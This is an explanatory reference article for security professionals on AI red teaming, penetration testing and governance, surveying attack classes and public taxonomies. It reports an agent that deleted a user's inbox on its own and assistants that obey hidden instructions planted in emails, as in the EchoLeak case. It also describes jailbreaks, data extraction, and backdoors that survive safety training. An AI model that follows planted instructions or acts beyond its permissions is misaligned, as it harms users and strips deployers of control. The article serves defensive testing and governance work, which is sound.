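# Red teaming and governance of generative AI systems: a reference for security professionals

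## What are AI red teaming, penetration testing and AI governance?

Artificial intelligence (AI) red teaming is structured testing that emulates attackers or ordinary users to find security and safety failures in an AI system. Penetration testing, an older practice from computer security, is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and prove exploitable weaknesses in a defined set of computer systems. AI governance is the set of organisational or legal arrangements that determine who must assess an AI system, who may approve it and who is accountable for it once people use it. Testing and governance depend on each other. If a tester gets a company's chatbot to hand over customer records, someone with authority still has to decide whether to fix the fault, switch the feature off or leave it running unchanged.

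Most of the systems discussed here are generative, meaning they produce new text, images, audio or video patterned on their training data.

### A deployed system, piece by piece

A typical chatbot or assistant is built around a language model, a large network of numerical weights that training has adjusted to predict the next piece of text from the text so far. The model produces a whole answer by repeating that prediction many times. Further training makes it more likely to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The model itself only turns an input into an output, and the software around it provides everything else.

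An assistant that summarises a worker's email shows how the parts of a generative AI system work together. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's own testing, uses one as its worked example. Suppose a company buys access to a model and builds such an assistant, and an employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail. Before the request reaches the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, containing the company's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. In a step called retrieval, the software then searches the mailbox, and perhaps the company's shared files, and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input, because the training data contains nothing from this morning. The assistant may also have tools, such as a calendar lookup or a function that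 sends replies. The model calls a tool by writing a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out with whatever permissions the company has granted.

| Part | In the email assistant | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The network that writes the summary | The developer that trained it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions about the job | The company, as deployer |
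| Retrieved data | Emails and shared files | Anyone who can email the employee or edit a file |
| Tools | Calendar lookup, sending replies | The company's programmers |
| Permissions | Which mailboxes the software can open, what it may send | The company's administrators |
| User's request | "Summarise this morning's mail" | The employee |

Much of the risk comes from retrieved data, because strangers can write it. The system prompt, the employee's request and the emails all reach the model as text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that language models often have difficulty distinguishing system-level instructions from user data. In their example, a scammer sends an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and shows the employee a malicious link, and an employee who clicks on it may lose data or install malware. This is prompt injection, one of several classes of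 attack that red teams look for.

Testing the model alone would miss much of this, since the damage depends on the mailbox, the link and the person reading. It also depends on what the model is used for. The same model could help somebody write stories or summarise patient records, and a mistake in a patient summary is far more serious. This is the reason for distinguishing the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the model plus the software, data, tools and permissions around it.

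The failures fall under security or safety. Security means protecting the system and its data from attackers, so a stolen mailbox is a security failure. Safety means protecting people from harm caused by the system's own behaviour, such as an assistant encouraging a distressed employee to self-harm. This can happen without an attacker, so Microsoft's testers play benign users who cause a failure by accident as well as criminals who try to cause one.

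A system is an agent once its model chooses and carries out actions with tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA, defines an agent as typically consisting of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. Larger agents contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. The email assistant becomes an agent when the company lets it decide which messages to answer. A hidden instruction in an email can then cause an action without any employee involved.

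On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", so recent NIST titles use SI, such as *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, so this report uses "AI" for both.

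### Weaknesses, exploits and authorised attacks

AI red teaming borrows most of its vocabulary from computer security. NIST's glossary defines a *vulnerability* as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Because the definition includes procedures, a company that lets any manager connect its AI assistant to the payroll folder has a vulnerability even if all its code is correct.

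The glossary of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2018) defines an exploit as software or data that takes advantage of a vulnerability to cause unintended consequences. The definition predates ChatGPT by four years, but it also covers the scammer's email, which is an exploit even if it consists entirely of ordinary English.

NIST's glossary lists seven definitions of *penetration testing* from different publications. The most common idea in them is that assessors, working under specific constraints, try to get past a system's security features. One version adds that testers often launch real attacks on real systems with the tools attackers use, and that they mostly look for combinations of vulnerabilities, because two small flaws together may give more access than either alone. The British definition stresses that the owner has authorised the test and wants to fix the problems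 it finds.

A conventional red team has a broader target. An organisation authorises the group to emulate a potential adversary against its defences as a whole. Under NIST's glossary entry for *red team*, the aim is to demonstrate both the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, the "blue team". While a penetration test of the servers behind the email assistant might produce a list of six flaws, a red team might use just one of them and see how long the company takes to notice. AI red teaming resembles both but differs chiefly because an AI system can fail badly without anybody breaking in.

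The phrase "AI red teaming" is also easy to misread. In AI red teaming, the target is an AI system, though testers sometimes use another model to attack it. Testers also increasingly use AI to attack ordinary software and networks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists this "AI-enhanced red teaming" among recent developments in conventional cybersecurity. A supplier that advertises "AI penetration testing" could be offering either service, so a buyer should ask what the testers will attack.

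### Where governance comes in

A governance framework is a set of roles, processes and controls for deciding who assesses a system, who approves it and who answers for it. A company may adopt a framework by choice or have one imposed by law. A control is a specific safeguard that an auditor can check, such as a rule that only two named administrators may extend an AI assistant's permissions.

Governance of technology risk is older than generative AI. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide to technology risk of every kind, describes governance as keeping risk management in line with the organisation's strategy and securing oversight and resources for it from senior leaders. Lower levels of the organisation list their risks in a risk register and pass it upwards, so that senior leaders can weigh those risks against others. In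 the email assistant example, a red team's finding about hidden instructions could become one entry in the register, with an owner, a planned safeguard and a note of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place. A named person then has to accept or refuse the residual risk.

Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams, which have the resources, develop the fixes. This separation keeps testers from evaluating their own fixes, but it works only if somebody follows up on the findings. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes performative without a process for tracking findings, ranking them, fixing them and checking the fixes.

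### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the Soviet Union was red and the United States was blue. The National Security Agency brought the practice into computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators acted as attackers against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work.

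Majumdar and colleagues also describe a second tradition of red teaming, which doesn't require a simulated attack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon set up red team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth eventually taught officers how to challenge assumptions and resist groupthink. Computer security mostly kept the narrower idea of a simulated attack, but extended it to entering buildings and deceiving staff. Much of the later argument about AI red teaming is over which of these traditions it should follow.

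Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018. At first the team looked for traditional security flaws and tried evasion attacks, which are inputs that cause a machine-learning model to misclassify what it receives. In 2021 it still concentrated on application security. The releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 led to many more products to test and a new kind of failure to look for, which was harmful answers. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

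Research on attacking language models took shape in 2022, when Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published one of the earliest large studies, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid crowd workers to try to draw harmful replies from models of several sizes in conversation, and released nearly 39,000 of the attacks. Of the kinds of model tested, only those trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger.

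The practice reached the public in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, where the White House co-hosted a red-teaming competition. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models from various companies. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the challenges as coaxing models into behaving badly, such as confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number.

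### One term, several kinds of test

That October, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), brought the term into US policy. It defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The order said that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods do this "most often", and it counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition differs greatly from ordinary security usage, because it covers more than security and does not strictly require an attack.

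President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* still uses the first sentence of the order's definition, taken from one of NIST's own publications, but omits the second. The remaining sentence doesn't mention red teams or adversaries. Read literally, it would cover a methodical accuracy check that a developer runs on its own product.

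In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term as third-party evaluation of an AI system for safety and security, and treats it as one part of software testing. Read strictly, this definition would exclude Microsoft's red team, whose members test their own employer's products. Microsoft's team emphasizes emulating real-world attacks against complete systems, which it distinguishes from running a model through a fixed set of safety questions.

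CSET objected to the DEF CON exercise's implication that red teaming an AI system means typing clever prompts into it. It called this "prompt hacking" and, citing other experts, compared it to boundary or stress testing, in which a tester pushes software to its limits to see where it fails. Prompt hacking also does not cover AI systems that take no written input. It focuses more on safety and leaves out much of what a security team would worry about, including theft of the model, theft of data through a connected plugin, and tampering with the training data so that the model misbehaves later.

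The stress-testing comparison seems right for the 2023 competition but is less convincing for prompts in general, because what a prompt can do depends on what the model is connected to. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which hand-written prompt injections first revealed a system's internal functions and then led it to generate and run a script that extracted private user data. This was a break-in carried out through prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple techniques often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, or better. The comparison therefore suits a chatbot that can only produce text much better than it suits an agent with access to files. CSET's point about theft and tampering holds in both cases, because a tester who only types into the chat window will not examine how the company stores the model or where its training data came from.

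Majumdar and colleagues want a much broader definition of red teaming that returns to the military tradition of challenging assumptions. They argue that a red team should start before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue through design, data, deployment and retirement. These questions are worth asking, but it is doubtful that all of this work should be called red teaming, because a buyer learns very little about what the testers did from a term that covers all of risk management.

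CSET warned that a legal duty to "red-team" a system would be wide open to interpretation without a shared definition, and that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure. A supplier could truthfully claim red teaming after one afternoon of asking a chatbot awkward questions or after a long attack on the complete system with its data and tools, so the customer has to ask what testing was done.

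## What attacks and failures does a red team look for?

A red team can start from one of several public catalogues of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in March 2025, sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal and what the attacker controls. An attacker may want to disrupt the service, make it produce wrong results, obtain private information, or misuse it by getting past the limits its owner has placed on its output. Some attackers can only send queries to the system, while others can edit documents the model will read, insert material into its training data, or change the model itself.

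### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, the method behind the scammer's email, works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which words it should obey. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a surname. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, thinks it unlikely that anyone will fully prevent prompt injection, because it exploits what the model is meant to do.

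A prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person typing. The attacker needs only access to the chat window, and can try to override the system prompt or read text that the application hides from users. If the model has tools, the attacker can also try to misuse them, for example by getting the model to run commands on a company database.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, shared document or email that somebody else's model later reads, so the victim is often the user. In demonstrations that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers made models give false summaries, hide sources and leak the user's uploaded files. An attacker could also use a malicious email to make the assistant reading it send similar emails to everybody in the user's contact list, so that the prompt spreads as a worm.

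Indirect injection matters most once a model has tools. If the email assistant can only write summaries, planted instructions can distort a summary, but nothing else happens unless an employee acts on it. If the assistant can also search company files and send replies, the same instructions can make it find a confidential file and send it to a stranger. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, because the assistant acts with the permissions the company gave it.

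An agent also feeds the result of each action back to the model before choosing the next one, so every page or file it opens is another chance for injection. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on a list of risks discussed below, warns that an injection stored there affects every later session that reads it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

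EchoLeak is a well-documented indirect injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker needed no access to Copilot and only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, Copilot followed the email's instructions and put confidential information from the employee's files or messages into its answer. The employee's own software then sent that information to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything and would have seen, at most,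 what looked like a broken image.

The underlying cause was that Copilot mixed text from outsiders with internal documents in the same input. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on which sites the interface could load content from, but each had a gap. Copilot could not send email on its own, but displaying an answer was enough to send data out, which someone reviewing only its list of tools might have missed.

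EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability with a working demonstration, but Microsoft reported no evidence that anybody had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case in which an attacker used prompt injection to take data from a production system.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or policy forbids. Safety training makes refusals more likely but often leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so the right input can still bring it out. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why such inputs exist. First, training also teaches the model to follow instructions and play roles, and an attacker can frame a request so that these aims conflict with refusing. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. A model may understand a rare language that hardly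 appeared in its safety examples, and may answer a question in that language that it would refuse in English.

Many jailbreaks need only query access. Attackers can also develop inputs on a model with public weights and then try them on closed models, where some also work. Anyone who can retrain a model, even through a fine-tuning service, may be able to remove all its refusals. The people harmed are often outsiders, such as the targets of a scam written using the model.

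People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and the two can overlap because a planted document can contain a jailbreak. But an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as having an email assistant forward an invoice, which is a problem only because a stranger asked for it. A model that refused every dangerous request could still be highly vulnerable to injection, so a good score on jailbreak tests doesn't show that an agent is secure.

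### Leaks of private and training data

A generative system can leak training data the model memorised, information the application put into the current input, or details of the model itself.

Models memorise some training data word for word, and larger models are more prone to it. An attacker with query access can extract this data by supplying the beginning of a passage and letting the model continue. Attackers who already know more can extract more. In one experiment, researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by starting from a single sentence and repeatedly letting the model extend it. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed personal details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, but sometimes attached them to the wrong owner.

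Text in the model's current input can be much easier to extract. For some combinations of model and dataset, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts written by application designers. In a system with retrieval, a user may be able to get the full text of a document just by asking for it, even if the application was only supposed to summarise it. A password in a system prompt is therefore a vulnerability, even if the prompt tells the model to keep it secret.

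Users sometimes carelessly type personal or financial data into a model, and the system later exposes it in another conversation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes this as a typical way for data to leak.

Copying the model through queries is harder. Researchers have worked out some internal dimensions and one layer of commercial models this way, which is far from a complete copy. Partial knowledge of a model can still help an attacker design stronger attacks on it.

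### Poisoned data and compromised components

Developers of large models collect training text from across the internet and can't inspect all of it. Companies that build on these models then add plugins, datasets and fine-tuned versions made by other people. An attacker who controls one of these components can compromise a system before it is finished. Controlling a relatively small part of the training data may be enough. Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content.

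Poisoning can create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular word or phrase appears. The model may then drop its safeguards or give wrong answers. Poisoned training data can also lead a programming assistant to suggest insecure code. Researchers have found that backdoors in ready-made models can survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A red team is unlikely to find the trigger by chance, so finding no problems through prompting is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model. The team also has to check where the model and its data came from.

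Poisoning can also happen after training. Researchers have shown that a single crafted document in a retrieval system's knowledge base can change what the model produces. In the email assistant, anyone with permission to edit a shared file could plant such a document.

### Agents with too many permissions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) uses the term *excessive agency* for agents that can do more than their job requires. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the problem to excessive functions, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. For example, an assistant that only needs to read mail might use a connector that can also delete it, or have access to every mailbox in the company when it needs only one. It might also be allowed to act without asking anyone. Prompt injection lets an attacker exploit these weaknesses, but an ambiguous request or a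 mistake by the model can trigger the same damaging action.

Cheah reports that the agent system OpenClaw worried security professionals in 2026, partly because agents with too many permissions had deleted users' files on their own. He links to a *Tom's Hardware* story about an OpenClaw agent that wiped the inbox of an AI alignment director at Meta. Unlike EchoLeak, which needed an attacker and had no known victims, this incident harmed a real user, and Cheah describes no attacker.

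### Denial of service

Generative models are expensive to run, and even a short request can set off a long stretch of reasoning or a chain of tool calls. Attackers may need only query access to exploit this, though stolen login details also work. They can also plant instructions in a document the model will read, such as to carry out a slow task first or to stop using its search function. Legitimate users then get a slow or useless service, and the owner may get a very large bill.

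OWASP calls this *unbounded consumption*. Invicti points out that limiting the number of requests is no longer enough when a single request can use so many resources, so testers should also measure the computation and money that a request uses.

### Harm without an attacker

A language model produces likely text, which may be false or harmful even when the user asks an innocent question. OWASP's category of *misinformation* covers output that is wrong or unsupported but credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or another agent. The damage depends on how the output is used. Invicti describes a programming assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with access to live systems might change them to fix the nonexistent flaw.

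Practitioners may be underestimating this class. In the vote for OWASP's 2026 list, they ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in OWASP's incident data. That was the widest gap for any entry. Security specialists are used to looking for intruders, so a red team made up only of them could easily underestimate this class too.

Besides making false statements, an assistant can encourage self-harm or treat people unfairly in answer to an ordinary question. Testers who play ordinary users should therefore also play people who are upset, confused or in a hurry.

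### How the public taxonomies divide the field

The catalogues overlap heavily but not completely. The table matches the classes above to the closest categories in NIST's 2025 catalogue and OWASP's two lists, with OWASP's entry numbers in brackets.

| Class | NIST, 2025 | OWASP language-model list, 2026 | OWASP agent list, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack | Prompt Injection (1) | Agent Goal Hijack (1) |
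| Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt Injection (1) | Agent Goal Hijack (1) |
| Jailbreak | Misuse enablement | Prompt Injection (1) | No separate entry |
| Data leakage | Privacy compromise | Sensitive Information Disclosure (2), Hidden Context Exposure (8) | No separate entry |
| Poisoning and components | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Supply Chain (4), Data and Model Poisoning (5) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (4), Memory & Context Poisoning (6) |
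| Excessive permissions | No separate class | Excessive Agency (3) | Tool Misuse (2), Identity & Privilege Abuse (3) |
| Denial of service | Availability breakdown | Unbounded Consumption (6) | No separate entry |
| Harm without an attacker | Excluded | Misinformation (7) | Cascading Failures (8), Rogue Agents (10) |

NIST's catalogue is most useful as a common vocabulary. To use its scheme, a tester must state what the attacker wants and controls, which is a good start on a threat model. The catalogue does not rank the attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly leave out failures that need no adversary, such as inaccuracy. They cover agents only in a short section and describe security research on agents as still in its early stages.

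On 9 November 2026, Hamin (2026) and four co-authors released a draft successor with the same title (SP 2400-102), which is open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and it has a new index for them. Its categories could still change, so a contract signed this month would do better to take its definitions from the 2025 edition.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary networks, and groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage. This suits a team that wants to describe a whole attack, from first access to final damage, in terms its security colleagues already use. Cheah assesses ATLAS against the four standard questions of threat modelling: what the team is working on, what can go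 wrong, what to do about it, and whether that was good enough. ATLAS helps answer the second, but he argues that a taxonomy alone is not enough to answer the others.

OWASP's lists are for setting priorities. OWASP (2026) wrote the language-model list for developers, architects and security teams, and updated it in August 2026. A practitioner vote counts for three quarters of the ranking, and incident data counts for the rest. That data comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify.

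OWASP ranked prompt injection first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend against injection so heavily that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed attacks, and victims of EchoLeak would have had very little to notice. The incident count doesn't show which explanation is correct, so a team should treat the ranking as informed opinion and reorder it for its own system. For example, excessive agency is a small risk for an assistant with no tools.

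The agent list, first published in December 2025, covers models that act with tools and memory. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, include risks that hardly arise with a single chatbot, such as forged messages between agents and polished explanations that persuade a person to approve a harmful action. They say the risks are not theoretical, but their announcement names an incident for only six of the ten. The other four include forged messages and misplaced human trust, so the evidence for those two looks thinner.

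The 2025 NIST catalogue and the two OWASP lists have no separate entry for assistants that encourage self-harm or discriminate against their users. NIST's misuse class covers people who deliberately bypass safeguards, and OWASP's misinformation entry covers wrong or misleading content. A red team that takes its test plan entirely from these lists could miss such failures, so it has to add tests for them based on who will use the product and for what.

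## How does AI red teaming differ from penetration testing?

A company can add its new AI email assistant to the targets of its yearly penetration test, and the testers may well find something, but an ordinary penetration test would leave out much of what an AI red team looks for. The table gives the typical differences, though some suppliers do both jobs in one engagement.

| | Penetration test | AI red teaming |
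|---|---|---|
| Target | A defined set of computers, networks or applications | A model, or the whole system around it |
| Goal | Find and prove exploitable weaknesses | Find ways the system could cause harm, with or without an attacker |
| Kind of failure | Break-ins, stolen data, disrupted service | The same, plus false, harmful or discriminatory output |
| Repeatability | The same input usually gives the same result | The same input may fail once and work the next time |
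| Test of severity | What the attacker could reach or change | Also who could get hurt, which may need a written policy or an expert |
| Fix | Usually a patch or a changed setting | Sometimes a patch, often a measure that only lowers the risk |
| Skills | Networks, software, offensive security | The same, plus machine learning and knowledge of the subject matter |
| End point | The testers have covered the agreed scope, or time has run out | Time has run out, because nobody can try every input |

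The target and goal matter most when the company writes the contract. A contract for a penetration test of the email assistant might list the web server, the login page and the connection to the mail system. An AI red team would also want to test the system prompt, the contents of the mailbox and the effect on the employee who reads the summaries. If a bad summary leads that employee to pay a fake invoice, the assistant has failed even if nobody broke into a server.

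*Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, a sponsored Cipher Brief column from the time of President Biden's order, recommended adding a data scientist or AI engineer to the usual security testers. It also called for continuous testing, arguing that an annual test can't keep up with systems that change so often. Ordinary software also changes often, but a company's AI assistant can behave differently after the developer updates the model, even if the company has changed nothing.

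Some of the contrast has little to do with AI, because conventional red teams also differ from penetration testers in testing detection and response. 7ASecurity's *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), a testing vendor's guide, similarly describes an AI penetration test as a search for every possible vulnerability and AI red teaming as a simulated targeted attack that tests detection and response. No test can find every vulnerability in a model that accepts any text, and neither description is a good fit for checking how a chatbot answers distressed users. The vendor's advice to choose by the company's maturity is still sensible, because a company with nobody watching the assistant's logs would learn little from a test of detection.

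Conventional penetration testers also use AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by CREST, a body that accredits security testing firms, on threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the attackers a particular organisation is likely to face. The research found that 81% of providers use AI beyond the experimental stage, although with limited autonomy. A customer can therefore infer very little about which kind of test they are getting from whether the testers use AI.

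### How new are the differences?

In November 2024, CISA defended treating AI red teaming as part of software testing by arguing that the features that make AI look special have always existed in software. This is a useful challenge to the table, because a difference that also appears in ordinary software can't justify a separate discipline by itself.

One difference is repeatability. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) by probability, so an attack that fails once may work on a later try. Switching off this deliberate randomness doesn't fully solve the problem. Vivian (2026), in *AI 黑魔法（04）*, a Taiwanese practitioner's guide, describes an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab switched it off, ran one prompt 1,000 times and still got 80 different answers, which first differed at the 103rd token. The cause was the way the server groups requests into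 batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the arithmetic, which produces tiny rounding differences. One of these can change which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If an attack works once in fifty tries on average, and each try is independent, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it succeed.

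CISA's best counterexample is the race condition, an error in which a program performs operations in the wrong order. These errors often occur unpredictably and are hard to reproduce. One in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Security testers have therefore dealt with intermittent failures before, but as one awkward class of bug, whereas an AI red team has to allow for variation with every prompt.

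CISA goes too far when it calls all software "fundamentally probabilistic". It cites Rice's theorem, that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. But the theorem applies equally to deterministic programs. CISA also cites a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing a byte or so of input could give an attacker full control of the machine. But software can be that sensitive to changes in its input and still produce the same result whenever it gets the same input.

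The causes of AI failures are also hard to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when a prompt produces something harmful, testers have little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that ordinary software can also be a black box, for example when a tester has only the compiled program or an outside company's interface. But the programmers of that software usually have readable source code. Nobody has an equivalent for a large model, although researchers have made some progress in interpreting what happens inside. A penetration tester who finds one web form that accepts database commands can therefore tell the programmers to check every other form for the same mistake, while an AI red team may only be able to hand over a list of prompts that worked.

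AI red teaming tests for harm to outsiders and harm to the organisation in the same exercise. Sinha and colleagues describe traditional cyber red teaming as mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation. In one operation, Microsoft's team jailbroke a model and connected it to speech recognition and speech generation software to make an automated telephone scammer. It could harm anyone who answered the phone, including people with no connection to Microsoft or its customers. Other software has also endangered outsiders. The Therac-25's victims were patients, and CISA gives the example of automatic braking, where a fault could kill a pedestrian. Protecting those people was a job for safety engineers rather than penetration testers.

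Judging harm is harder in AI red teaming than in most security work. Microsoft's testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. This gives a count, but somebody still has to decide how lopsided it must be to qualify as a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues say such decisions need a detailed policy, whereas traditional vulnerabilities are usually straightforward to grade. Traditional security also requires judgement, since a company must decide how much a leaked file matters, but the leak itself is not in dispute.

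The last difference is that some AI weaknesses have no complete patch. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns buyers that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues identify another such weakness in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an image classifier. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade with little progress on making models robust.

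Ordinary security has two famous problems of this kind. Spectre is a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. When a prediction is wrong, the discarded work can leave traces that reveal secret data. Experts consider the class unpatchable. The second problem is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the networks that make up the internet use to exchange routes for traffic. It is inherently insecure but too entrenched to replace. Sinha and colleagues describe how the industry responds to both problems by patching known exploits and adding layers of protection that make attacks harder.

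Spectre and BGP show that security professionals can live with a flaw they can't remove, which weakens the case for treating AI as a wholly separate field. But they are exceptions, since a small code change fixes most security flaws, while prompt injection affects practically every assistant that reads strangers' text. BGP is also hard to fix because it would have to be replaced everywhere, whereas nobody yet has a replacement design that would prevent prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues are still fairly hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become much less of a problem without being eliminated, as happened with the buffer overflow, an old error in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for.

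### An ordinary flaw in an AI product

Generative AI systems can still have conventional software flaws. Microsoft's team tested a generative AI application that processes video and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for converting audio and video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. An attacker could upload a specially made video file and potentially reach internal resources and gain higher privileges.

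The finding belongs entirely in the penetration-testing column of the table. The weakness had a standard name and catalogue number, and the product's engineers fixed it in a conventional way, by updating FFmpeg and moving it into an isolated environment with no network access. A red team that only typed prompts into the application would almost certainly have missed the weakness, and safety training for the model would not have helped.

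Bullwinkel and colleagues cite another case that is harder to classify as either AI red teaming or penetration testing. Outside researchers found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by using the lengths of the tokens. The flaw was in how the services sent the model's output, not in the model itself, and the only remedy was to transmit the data more securely. Someone who specializes only in jailbreaks or only in networks might miss such a flaw, because finding it requires knowledge of both tokens and network traffic.

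### What 168 papers can and cannot show

Microsoft's testers examined both the model and the software around it. Sinha and colleagues argue that this is rare, based mainly on a comparison of the engagement stages mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported pre-engagement work (such as agreeing on scope and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described a red team attacking an AI component.

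The counts come from an earlier systematic review, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), a technical report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Six of its seven authors also wrote *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, so the later paper repeats the finding without independently confirming it. It also gives no search terms and no rule for which papers to include.

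Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming* (2025), a security vendor's account of the review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers covered only direct prompt attacks, about 5% covered retrieval databases, and only 8 papers reported responsible disclosure of their findings. These figures are second-hand and should be treated as approximate. The article also gives the share of jailbreaking attacks as 85%, which doesn't match 93 out of 99 unless the two figures measure different things.

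The "none of 99" figure doesn't show what AI red teams do in practice. Researchers publish papers to report new attacks and have no particular reason to describe a contract or a planning meeting, while companies have good reasons to keep their testers' reports private. Microsoft's January 2025 account of the video application is at least one clear counterexample, since it starts with a scan of the services the application used.

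The reviewers may have counted zero cyber papers about attacking a model partly because they filed any such paper under "AI". The comparison still supports the narrower claim that two groups of researchers publish separately and that each tends to describe only part of the job.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) conducted 22 interviews with practitioners about how they define, create and evaluate the datasets used in red teaming. The sample is small and covers one part of the process, and people may describe their own work too favourably, but interviews can reveal steps that never appear in published papers. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine also criticise most existing work for emphasising technical benchmarks and attack success rates, which is consistent with the paper counts.

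### Should AI red teaming be a branch of cyber red teaming?

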